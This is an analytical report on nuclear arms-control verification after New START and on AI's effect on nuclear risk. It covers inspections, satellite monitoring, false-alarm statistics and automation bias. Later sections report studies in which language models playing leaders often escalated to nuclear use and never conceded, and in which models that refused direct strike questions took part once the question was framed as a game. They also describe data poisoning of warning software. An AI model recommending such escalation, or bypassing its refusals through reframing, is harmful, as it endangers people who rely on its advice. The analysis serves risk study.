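The procedure had weaknesses. Russian inspectors worried that the American Trident submarine missile could carry more than eight warheads, and they objected to the hard covers over its front section. Once an inspection was announced, Russia had an hour to lock down the base. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, this was often long enough to move mobile launchers out.

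### What stopped in 2020, 2023 and 2026

The two governments paused inspections in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed them. (Morić and Korda date the last inspections to 2021.) Data exchanges and notifications continued until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The U.S. State Department (2025) reports that Washington withheld its own data from 1 March 2023 and its notifications from 1 June. Washington also stopped sharing test-flight measurements.

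When New START expired in February 2026, its limits on warheads and missiles ended, as did its ban on interfering with national technical means, such as satellites. Each country can still watch the other, but the treaty no longer prohibits either from hiding its launchers.

In the last years of the treaty, American intelligence could rule out a large Russian build-up without inspections, but not a small excess over the limits. The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it also thought that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this assessment relied on national technical means. Analysts could also compare what they saw with years of inspection reports and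 with Russia's declaration of September 2022, but these records will become less useful over time.

### How much can ten inspections find?

Random inspections can reveal cheating even if inspectors see only a small share of the weapons. The United States has 400 deployed ICBMs with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. Suppose it secretly put two extra warheads on 20 of them, gaining 40 warheads, or 2.6 per cent of New START's limit. Russian inspectors then open ten of the 400 silos at random.

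The first silo they choose has a 380 in 400 chance of being one without extra warheads. If it is, the second has a 379 in 399 chance, and so on. The chance that all ten are clean is the product of these fractions:

380/400 × 379/399 × … × 371/391 ≈ 0.595

The inspectors therefore have a chance of about 40 per cent of finding at least one violation. In general, if *K* of *N* silos contain a violation and inspectors choose *n* silos, the chance of finding at least one is

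P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The table shows how the result changes with more inspections and with a smaller violation.

| Silos inspected, out of 400 | Chance of detection if 20 hold extra warheads | Chance of detection if 5 hold extra warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 20 | 65% | 23% |
| 30 | 80% | 32% |
| 50 | 94% | 49% |
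| 100 | More than 99% | 76% |

Inspectors would probably miss a violation involving five missiles, but it would add only ten warheads. If the extra warheads stayed on 20 missiles for five years and inspectors picked ten missiles at random each year, the chance of detection would rise to about 93 per cent. A cheating government would have to accept that risk for a modest gain.

Real inspections differ from this model in ways that mostly help a country that cheats. New START's ten visits a year also had to cover submarines and bombers, so fewer than ten were available for silos. Inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile, so the host country could have put the extra warheads at one base and hoped inspectors would visit another. The formula also assumes that the host cannot correct the violation after learning where the inspectors are going. However, inspectors could use satellite images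 of unusual activity to decide which base to visit, rather than choosing at random.

### Why stored and non-strategic warheads are harder to verify

The sampling method requires a complete list of places to look. Satellites can supply that list for silos, but a nuclear warhead is much smaller than a missile or bomber, so it could be in any of hundreds of buildings or on the back of a lorry. New START did not allow inspectors into warhead stores.

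Washington's wish to limit Russia's non-strategic weapons makes verification harder. GAO points out that many of the Russian missiles and aircraft that can deliver these weapons also carry conventional ones. A satellite image of a launcher therefore does not show whether it has a nuclear role. Counting the warheads would require access to storage sites, and experience suggests that Russia would resist. According to Acton and colleagues, the United States negotiated from 1998 to 2003 for access to Russian warhead stores whose security it was paying to improve, and even then its personnel could go only as far as the surrounding fence.

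Secrecy also limits what inspectors could do inside a site. Both governments classify details of warhead design. The American rules cover a warhead's total weight, its dimensions and the amount of plutonium or enriched uranium in it. Inspectors could not look at a warhead directly or take measurements that would reveal any of this. Negotiators have therefore looked for ways to check the sites, the containers or a warhead's radiation without revealing the warhead's design.

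### Inspecting empty sites

Showing that a building contains no nuclear warheads is easier than counting the warheads in a full one. An empty building has no warheads whose secrets inspectors could learn, and a radiation detector there should register nothing unusual. Acton and colleagues propose inspections of empty sites, which would test this approach.

Once the two sides had agreed on a pair of sites, they would exchange maps, floor plans and photographs of the containers there. An inspection team would arrive within 60 days. All traffic in and out of the inspection area would have to stop 24 hours before the team entered the country. The inspectors would then have 12 hours to examine rooms and containers in any order, as well as up to two vehicles. The host would provide a light cylinder one metre long and half a metre wide, representing the smallest plausible warhead container, and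 the inspectors could check its size. If the cylinder could pass through a doorway, the inspectors could examine the room behind it. The host could cover sensitive equipment, but the inspectors could check covered objects with a radiation detector.

The main weakness is that the host could move warheads out after a site is chosen and before it is inspected. Acton and colleagues accept this risk in a voluntary arrangement, and satellites would monitor the site in the meantime. A treaty could close the gap by letting inspectors name the site only after they arrive in the country, as New START did. A host could also put heavy shielding around a hidden warhead. Inspectors might compensate by measuring for longer, but the two governments would have to work out how much longer.

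Russia and the United States have used radiation detectors under earlier treaties, but not to inspect each other's warhead stores. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research organised a field experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland, in verifying the absence of nuclear weapons. Morić and Korda cite it as a model for the first stage of their scheme for storage sites.

### Tagged containers

For sites that do hold warheads, inspectors could count containers instead. Neither country is likely to store a warhead outside its container, because of the danger of an accident. Each container would have a unique identifier, and a seal could show whether anyone had opened it since the last visit. Under the treaty that Acton and colleagues outline, the two governments would exchange a full list of containers every 180 days and report changes every ten days. Inspectors would enter a sample of storage rooms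 and compare the containers with the list.

Inspectors could usually accept the host country's declaration that a container held a warhead, because declaring a warhead in an empty container would only use up part of the host's own allowance. But some large Russian containers, which the United States supplied for transport, can hold more than one standard container, so inspectors would have to open some of them and count the containers inside. They would also have to exempt warheads in transit, since neither government would let the other stop a nuclear convoy.

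The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024), an American research institute, proposes warhead "passports" that would record each movement of a warhead through a closed system of sites. Monitoring equipment on containers, lorries, railcars and aircraft would supply data to compare with the passports. This would make it harder to falsify a movement, because the host country would also have to falsify the records of the equipment that handled the warhead. The system would not reveal a warhead that the host had left out from the beginning.

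The two countries would still have to rely on intelligence to find warheads outside the system. Acton and colleagues think this would be enough while each side had several thousand warheads, because a secret stockpile would need hundreds of warheads to matter, and its guards and equipment would be hard to hide. The argument weakens as the ceiling falls, since a smaller secret stockpile would then matter.

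### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

When a country says it is dismantling warheads, inspectors would need evidence that each object is a real warhead before it enters the dismantlement plant. If they only counted containers, a country with 4,000 warheads could hide 200, send 200 empty containers to the plant in their place, and report a stockpile of 3,800 while still having 4,000.

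Two kinds of radiation test could provide that evidence. An attribute test checks whether an object has agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium of a certain composition. A template test compares the object with one that both sides accept as a genuine warhead of the same type. Either measurement would normally reveal secrets, so an information barrier between the detector and the inspector would process the data and display only an approved result, perhaps a green light for a warhead and a red one for anything else.

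Researchers have tested versions of these systems in computer models and experiments, but in 2021 Acton and colleagues judged the technology "far from ripe" for use in a treaty. The hardest problem is trusting the equipment. An inspector must be sure that the host has not altered the device to show a green light for a fake, especially if software produces the result. The host must be sure that the device does not secretly store or transmit design information. Neither side could easily accept a machine that only the other had built, so they would have to develop and test it together.

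A zero-knowledge comparison is meant to reduce how much secret information the equipment handles. The term comes from cryptography and means proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one version, the host preloads a set of detectors with the reverse of the radiation pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. If the inspected object matches, the two patterns add up to a uniform result that contains no design information, while a different object leaves visible irregularities. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use with which object, so the host cannot prepare a special set for a fake. As with a template, both sides must first accept at least one object as a real warhead.

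The James Martin Center would apply a related cryptographic tool to records instead of warheads, so that one side could check the other's data on transport and handling without reading all of it. This could keep convoy locations secret. But a cryptographic proof can show only that the records pass an agreed test, and someone could still have entered false information.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the more intrusive verification technologies, including devices for measuring warhead radiation, might need another 5 to 10 years of development. American funding has been uneven. The early research office at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, spent nothing on arms control verification projects in 2020 and $18.3 million in 2022. The agency's nonproliferation work has since been cut, according to the Federation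 of American Scientists.

The first Trump administration hoped to avoid some of these problems by monitoring the gates of warhead plants. Inspectors used X-ray scanners at missile factories under the 1987 INF Treaty. Acton and colleagues doubt that such scanners could identify a warhead in a container inside an armoured vehicle without revealing the warhead's design. Gate monitoring would probably still need an information barrier.

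### Satellites instead of inspectors

Most of these methods would require Russia to let Americans into places even more sensitive than the bases it closed to them. Morić and Korda assume that Russia will not allow this. They propose a temporary agreement that keeps New START's limits, data exchanges and notifications but replaces inspectors with satellites. Each country would help the other see its weapons, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

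| Object | What the host would do | What satellites could show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos and submarine tubes | Open the door or hatch at an agreed time | Whether there is a missile inside | Covers or inflatable decoys could mislead |
| Warheads on missiles | Uncover the front section of a chosen missile | The number of re-entry vehicles | Satellites cannot tell a warhead from a decoy |
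| Bombers and mobile launchers | Paint on codes or symbols | How many are at each base | Launchers on patrol may be out of sight |
| Storage sites | Restrict traffic; lay sand or chains across roads | Traces of vehicles | Small transfers could escape notice |

Satellites are good at detecting new silos. In 2021 outside analysts found hundreds under construction in northern China. It is harder to tell whether an existing silo holds a missile. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres show that a silo door is open, but may not show what is inside. In one such image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda saw five bumps that could have been either missile canisters or watertight seals. Some American military satellites can achieve 10 centimetres or better, as analysts worked out from a classified photograph that Trump posted in 2019. Morić and Korda think this would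 probably be enough to show whether a missile is inside, in good weather and with the host country's cooperation.

A host can also predict when a satellite will pass and could load a missile between visits. Loading one of Russia's large SS-18 missiles into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to return more often than that. Simulations suggest that commercial satellites already pass over often enough.

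For storage sites, the proposal relies on radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare two radar images of the same ground to detect vehicle tracks that an ordinary photograph would not show. Analysts used this method to find military vehicle tracks near Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. Morić and Korda also show it working at an electricity substation in Canada. These examples show that radar can detect vehicle movement, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

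Counting warheads is the weakest part of the scheme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing ICBMs and another 200 to 300 to its submarines without building a launcher. Satellites might detect the work, but they could not show the added warheads unless Russia uncovered the missiles. Even then, they could not prove that an object was nuclear. But the inspected country would gain nothing by passing off a decoy as a warhead, so the satellite count would still give an upper limit for the missile on display.

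Negotiators could assign each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so that inspectors would not have to look under the nose cone. Such a rule is easy to check but imprecise. Counting every American ICBM at its maximum load would attribute up to 800 warheads to the present 400 missiles, over half of New START's warhead limit. If the rule instead counted each missile at its present load of one, the United States could add hundreds of warheads without breaking it.

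Morić and Korda point to the 1979 SALT II agreement as a precedent. It never entered into force, but both countries observed it until 1986 and relied largely on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. That experience is less encouraging than they suggest. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from a conservative think tank, reports that the American government did not consider verification of some of SALT II's provisions effective. SALT II also mainly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than the warheads on each missile.

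The scheme addresses Russia's objection to foreign inspectors at its bases, but it still depends heavily on Russian cooperation. Russia would have to open silos at the US's request and uncover warheads when other countries' satellites might be able to photograph them. Morić and Korda reply that images taken from hundreds of kilometres away would show little about warhead design, and that governments have published clearer photographs themselves. Russia may still refuse, since its reasons for suspending inspections were mainly political.

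### Machine learning and its errors

Satellites produce more images than people can study, so Morić and Korda want AI to do the first sorting. In a demonstration with radar images from 2020, an algorithm found aircraft at Russia's Dyagilevo air base and classified them by type. In the proposed system, a similar program would monitor bomber bases in all weather. In clear weather, it would direct a high-resolution camera to the bombers to read the codes painted on them. Other programs would look for unusual changes around storage sites and alert an analyst.

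The demonstration shows that the task is possible, but Morić and Korda give no error rates, which matter greatly when violations are rare. Suppose a program examines 10,000 images of storage sites and only one shows a forbidden transfer. If the program detects 95 per cent of real transfers and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other images, it will produce about 200 false alarms. Each alarm would have about a 1 in 210 chance of being correct. Analysts could make the program less sensitive, but it would miss more real transfers. They could also check each alarm with another sensor, which is why combining radar and cameras is useful.

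Errors are easier to manage if they are random. In the earlier example of 20 illegal missiles among 400, if a remote check had an 80 per cent chance of detecting extra warheads on an illegal missile, ten checks would find a violation about 34 per cent of the time, slightly less often than ten perfect inspections. Fifty checks would find one about 88 per cent of the time. Morić and Korda expect that governments could agree to more checks each year if no foreign team had to visit, so many imperfect checks could be better than a few good ones.

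Deception by the host removes this advantage, because a cover that makes three re-entry vehicles look like one may work in all fifty images. Error rates measured on honest displays would be a poor guide to error rates on deceptive ones. Training images of ordinary air bases may also include few realistic decoys, so developers would need to test the program against people trying to fool it.

A government would find it difficult to accuse another of cheating based only on a program's high score for an image. It would need to show the image and explain what was wrong. Commercial satellite images help because a government can publish them without revealing what its own satellites can do. Satellites can photograph bombers but not the software in a command system, which would need a different method of checking.

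### Are unverified limits worth having?

In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of New START naive. They argued that Russia could not be trusted and that unenforceable agreements did nothing for American security. This criticism combines two problems, detecting violations and enforcing compliance. Inspectors can help with detection, but they cannot make the other side correct a violation. New START had thorough verification, and Russia was still able to suspend the treaty.

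The concern about secrecy is stronger. Morić and Korda acknowledge that Russia publishes far less about its nuclear forces than the United States does. An American president who secretly exceeded a limit would risk exposure by Congress or the press, while a Russian president would face less risk of exposure at home. Without inspections, the United States could end up observing a limit that Russia was secretly exceeding.

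Supporters of unverified limits reply that the alternative may be no limits and even less information. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020), in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, consider it practically impossible to fully verify Chinese and US stocks of nuclear material, so each government would have to decide whether it was better off with the other's figures than without them. Declarations can be useful even if nobody can confirm them immediately, because a false figure may later conflict with other intelligence. Morić and Korda add that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to answer questions is often a better warning.

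The value of an unverified limit depends on what it covers. A ceiling on silos or bombers would be useful without inspectors because satellites could detect a large breach. A limit on stored warheads would rest almost entirely on trust. Putin's one-year offer fell between the two because it covered both launchers and deployed warheads. The American assessment of 2024 suggests that the United States could have detected a large breach but might have argued for months about a small one.

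A small breach would matter little militarily while each side had more than 1,500 deployed warheads, but the suspicion of one could still damage an agreement. In 2024 Russia may have gone slightly over the limit, or the American estimate may have been slightly wrong. Without inspections, even a government that keeps to the limit has no easy way to prove it. If inspections had been running, Russia could have let a team choose a missile and count its warheads. Resuming the twice-yearly data exchange would help a little, because each side would have exact figures to compare with its own intelligence.

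## How could AI raise or lower the risk of nuclear use?

A program that misreads a satellite image may cause a dispute over a treaty, but the same kind of error in an early-warning system could help convince a president that missiles are on their way. Nobody can estimate this danger from experience, because no country with a missile-warning system has suffered a nuclear attack, and governments keep the details of their systems secret. The evidence consists of past accidents, experiments with people and software, and arguments about how one error could lead to another.

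### AI and the modernisation of American nuclear command

The United States is modernising a command system that General John Hyten, when he led Strategic Command, called "robust, resilient, and ancient". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that parts of it date from the 1960s. Kadlec (2026) testified for the Pentagon before the House Armed Services Committee in April that modernising the system would remain a priority.

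New equipment does not have to include machine learning, and officials have been vague about where they would use it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority, Shanahan reports. Cotton also described how AI could benefit nuclear command systems, while insisting that a human stay in the loop, according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*. In 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed modernising nuclear command and integrating AI and autonomous systems as two separate tasks, Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. These remarks show an intention to use AI but do not identify the decisions it would affect.

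Shanahan had seen no evidence of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command. But a year later, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Kimball gives no example of a nuclear command system that uses AI, so the two accounts are hard to compare.

AI could also affect the risk of nuclear use indirectly, and this route is better documented. The Pentagon is building a network to connect its conventional forces, with AI software that processes battlefield data and suggests responses. It plans to integrate the network with nuclear command "where appropriate", according to Klare and Liang (2024) in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*.

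### Perimeter and Poseidon

Russia's best-known automated nuclear system is older than modern machine learning. The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Depp and Scharre (2024), in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe how it is thought to work once someone has activated it:

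1. A network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear attack.
2. If the sensors detect one, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
3. If no signal arrives, the system bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

In this version a person still makes the final decision. In an Asia Times article, Gabriel Honrada instead writes that Perimeter itself gives the go-ahead, based on seismic, radiation and air-pressure readings and the loss of contact with Moscow. Outsiders cannot settle which account is right. Senior Russian officials called the system combat ready in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it, but neither statement is evidence that it uses AI.

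Perimeter may reduce the danger of a launch on an uncertain warning, because leaders have less reason to launch if they are sure that their country will retaliate even after their deaths. But an accident could be catastrophic. If an explosion coincided with a communications failure while the system was active, a junior officer might suddenly have authority to launch, with little means of checking what had happened and no superior to ask.

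Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the first submarine built specially for it, the Khabarovsk, was on sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026. Press reports call Poseidon autonomous, which means at least that it can travel without a crew, but they do not show that it could decide for itself whether to attack.

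Depp and Scharre worry about what could happen while a nuclear-armed underwater drone is on patrol. A state that fires a ballistic missile has already decided to carry out a nuclear strike, but it could send out a drone as a warning and decide later whether to attack. In the meantime, it would depend on a radio link and the drone's own software. Such links sometimes fail, and in 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it.

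It is unclear whether Russia plans to use Poseidon this way. According to the Greek site Gazzetta, experts interviewed by the Daily Telegraph thought Russia was extremely unlikely to use it against a country such as Britain unless a nuclear war had already begun. The United States may face a similar choice, because its new B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew. An American general said in 2016 that the B-21 would always have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons, but Depp and Scharre point out that this was not official policy.

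### False alarms

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several ICBMs. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, suspected a fault because there were too few missiles for a real attack and the early-warning radars had not detected them. He correctly reported a malfunction.

Depp and Scharre use the case to argue that automated systems often lack Petrov's understanding of context. Their argument is partly convincing. Programmers could have written both of his checks into the software, and a rule requiring radar confirmation would also have rejected the alarm. But Petrov had the advantage that he could question the alarm even if no one had foreseen the problem.

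Software would have had more trouble with an American false alarm in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working command computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so someone had to look beyond that data to recognise the error. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) therefore argues that an AI system assessing only the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack.

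Machine learning could also introduce new errors. Developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train warning software largely on simulations. Klare and Liang warn that such software might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations and mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. An alert could also mislead by presenting a guess about intentions as an observation, for example if a program trained to recognise the fuelling of a missile reported "preparing to launch" instead of "fuelling".

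Attacks, like treaty violations, are rare, so even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. Suppose also that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a one in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a day without an attack. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 1,100 alarms, 99, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

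In general, if *p* is the daily probability of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting it and *f* the daily probability of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table keeps detection at 99 per cent and changes the other two numbers. All of them are illustrative.

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
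|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Ordinary day, better software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, software less reliable | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

In a crisis, leaders would be right to take an alarm more seriously, although about one in eleven would still be false. The last row is the most worrying. A crisis brings unusual flights, exercises and jamming, which may not have been in the software's training data. If these conditions made false alarms a hundred times more frequent, an alarm would again be real only 9 per cent of the time, but leaders who did not know this might still think it was 91 per cent likely to be real.

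The American practice of checking satellites against radars greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm if their errors are independent. If each sensor had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days. But if the same software processed both sets of data, a flaw in it could cause a false alarm from both sensors. If that happened once in a million days, an alarm from both sensors on an ordinary day would be real only about half the time.

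### Experiments on automation bias

A false alarm leads to war only if people act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them more likely to do so. Much of the evidence for this bias comes from civilian tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

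For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 future army officers, all cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and had done the same test in 2022.

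The cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate the risk of following a bad recommendation because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

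Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. Distrusting a correct system can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

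West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment could not establish this. The cadets knew more about AI, took the test three years later and had done better when practicing the task. They were also volunteers earning a small course credit, not generals deciding whether an attack was under way. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning.

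In its most relevant result for nuclear warning, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that it was still being tested. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore place great trust in a warning system that had worked well for years, even though nobody could have tested it on a real attack.

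### Language models in simulated crises

Staff could also use a language model to summarise intelligence or draft options. Shanahan considers this a more immediate risk than people realise, because a model used outside nuclear command could influence an assessment that later reaches the president with no mention of the model's role. Researchers have given such models fictional crises to see what they might recommend.

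In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side was told.

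| Share of appearances in which a model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, so 7 per cent is a single game, in which Gemini chose all-out war. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to the accident rule, which escalated a less extreme choice, but in some footnotes he describes all-out war as the model's own decision. Both sides used nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95 per cent of games, but signalling is a much lower threshold than using a weapon.

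GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

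These games do not show how likely a real government would be to use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, in a contest that one side had to win. No people played for comparison, and later models may behave differently. An earlier study that Payne cites compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

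A model's behaviour can depend on how the problem is presented. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A military that tested a model only with direct questions, or without time pressure, could therefore badly misjudge what the model would recommend in a crisis.

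### Less time and less explanation

AI could leave people less time for judgement even if it made no errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military reportedly used software called the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. An army that can strike more targets each day gives its opponent less time to work out whether the attacks are aimed at its nuclear forces. If the opponent assumes the worst, it may put those forces on higher alert, and the first army may read the alert as preparation for a nuclear attack. Each side would also have a reason to automate more of its decisions to keep up.

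An AI recommendation that nobody can explain makes the shortage of time worse. People generally cannot translate a machine-learning system's internal numbers into reasons. Lin points out that such a system can find that certain signals tend to accompany an attack but not establish why. If it rated an attack as 90 per cent certain, the president's advisers might be unable to say which piece of evidence mattered most or whether a harmless event could have produced it. With only minutes left, they could do little more than accept the figure or ignore it.

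A false warning is more likely to start a war if a country relies on silo-based missiles, which it faces pressure to "use or lose", than if its missiles are on hidden submarines and it can wait until it is clear whether an attack has happened.

### Tampering with the data

An intruder could make nuclear use more likely without access to launch controls. Klare and Liang describe "data poisoning", which means secretly altering the examples a program learns from so that it later makes mistakes. A corrupted warning program could miss a real attack or report a false one. Shanahan adds that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of a leader's statements, which might influence officers and intelligence analysts even if the warning system was working properly.

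An attacker that wrongly believed it had disabled its rival's warning system might also take risks it would otherwise avoid. If the victim found an intruder in its command network during a crisis, its leaders could fear that they were about to lose the ability to retaliate and decide to act while they still could, even if the intruder only wanted to spy.

### Threats to second-strike forces

AI in one country can also increase the pressure to launch in another. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to find, which helps a country keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If Russia believed that American AI could track its mobile launchers, it might disperse them earlier in a crisis, load more warheads onto missiles it could launch on warning, or plan to fire sooner. Each of these steps would make a false alarm more dangerous.

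Klare and Liang expect mobile launchers to become vulnerable before submarines do. Swarms of reconnaissance drones could search for the launchers while software combined radar, satellite and electronic data and identified the launchers' routines. Tracking submarines across an ocean would require sensors that are still immature.

Finding most of the launchers would not be enough for a disarming strike. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, about five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 0.6 per cent. Those odds should discourage a rational attacker, but the defender does not know the true percentage and may fear a flaw that exposes many launchers at once, such as a broken code or a predictable patrol route.

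Reconnaissance drones could raise the risk of nuclear use even if they found nothing. The defender might mistake drones near its missile bases for attack drones. If one malfunctioned and hit a launcher, the crash could look like the start of a larger attack.

Even AI used outside nuclear command could raise the same fear during a conventional war, because some satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In one of Lin's scenarios, a country gives an AI system authority to attack satellites that help guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Planning software could cause a similar mistake by recommending a command post as a target without identifying its nuclear role.

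### Possible benefits

The false-alarm calculation also shows how AI could make nuclear use less likely. If software reduced false alarms tenfold by better distinguishing missiles from harmless events, an alarm on an ordinary day would be five times as likely to be real. Increasing the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change that likelihood, but it would reduce the chance of missing an attack. Depp and Scharre argue that better warning could strengthen deterrence by making a successful surprise attack less likely.

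AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If software resolved conflicting signals two minutes sooner, a president with eight minutes to decide could have ten. This would help only if officials let the president use the extra time to think instead of demanding an earlier answer.

Some human errors are easy for a machine to catch. A program that compared incoming data with a library of exercises might have recognised the 1979 training tape, without needing authority to judge whether an attack was real. Lin suggests that AI could also help to continuously monitor the reliability of people with access to nuclear weapons, by flagging concerns for a person to review, and could identify authorised staff by features such as their walk. Mistakes in these tasks could be unfair to an employee or delay someone's entry, but people would usually have time to correct them.

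Software could make communications more reliable by predicting which parts are about to fail, so that technicians can replace them before a crisis, and by routing messages around damaged links. Leaders who trusted their communications to survive an attack would have less reason to send orders early. Klare and Liang caution that extra software also makes a command system more complex and can cause unexpected failures.

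The case for these benefits is mostly theoretical, as is much of the case against AI, and secrecy makes both hard to test. The benefits are most plausible where errors have minor consequences and people have time to review the output and a clear way to tell whether it was right. Maintenance meets all three conditions, while judging in a few minutes whether a nuclear attack has begun meets none. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or reducing human involvement in launches, probably outweigh the benefits.

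### What a person in the loop cannot prevent

A rule that a person must authorise every launch would, if obeyed, stop a machine from firing nuclear weapons by itself, but a person could still authorise a launch by mistake. In Lin's extreme case, a fully automated chain turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation, and the national leader's only information comes from the machine.

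Operators can also misunderstand a system they officially control. In 2003, American Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq war. Depp and Scharre note that humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the highly automated system. They also doubt that a person can passively watch a machine for hours and then suddenly recognise a fault and take over. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with radars that showed nothing, but an officer who received a single assessment that software had combined from several sensors might not know that the sensors disagreed.

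Keeping a person in the loop also does little to reassure an opponent that fears losing its submarines or mobile launchers, because a human leader can order a first strike too. A president's control over nuclear weapons would not prevent a conventional commander, or a program acting for one, from attacking a satellite that the other side's nuclear forces relied on.

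## What have the United States and Russia promised about human control?

The United States and Russia have each promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but they word the promise differently. The differences matter most for the warning and briefing that come before an order to use the weapons.

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that major powers declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. The table compares what governments have stated since, in the wording given by the Arms Control Association. The Russian entries are unofficial machine translations.

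| Statement | Human role | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
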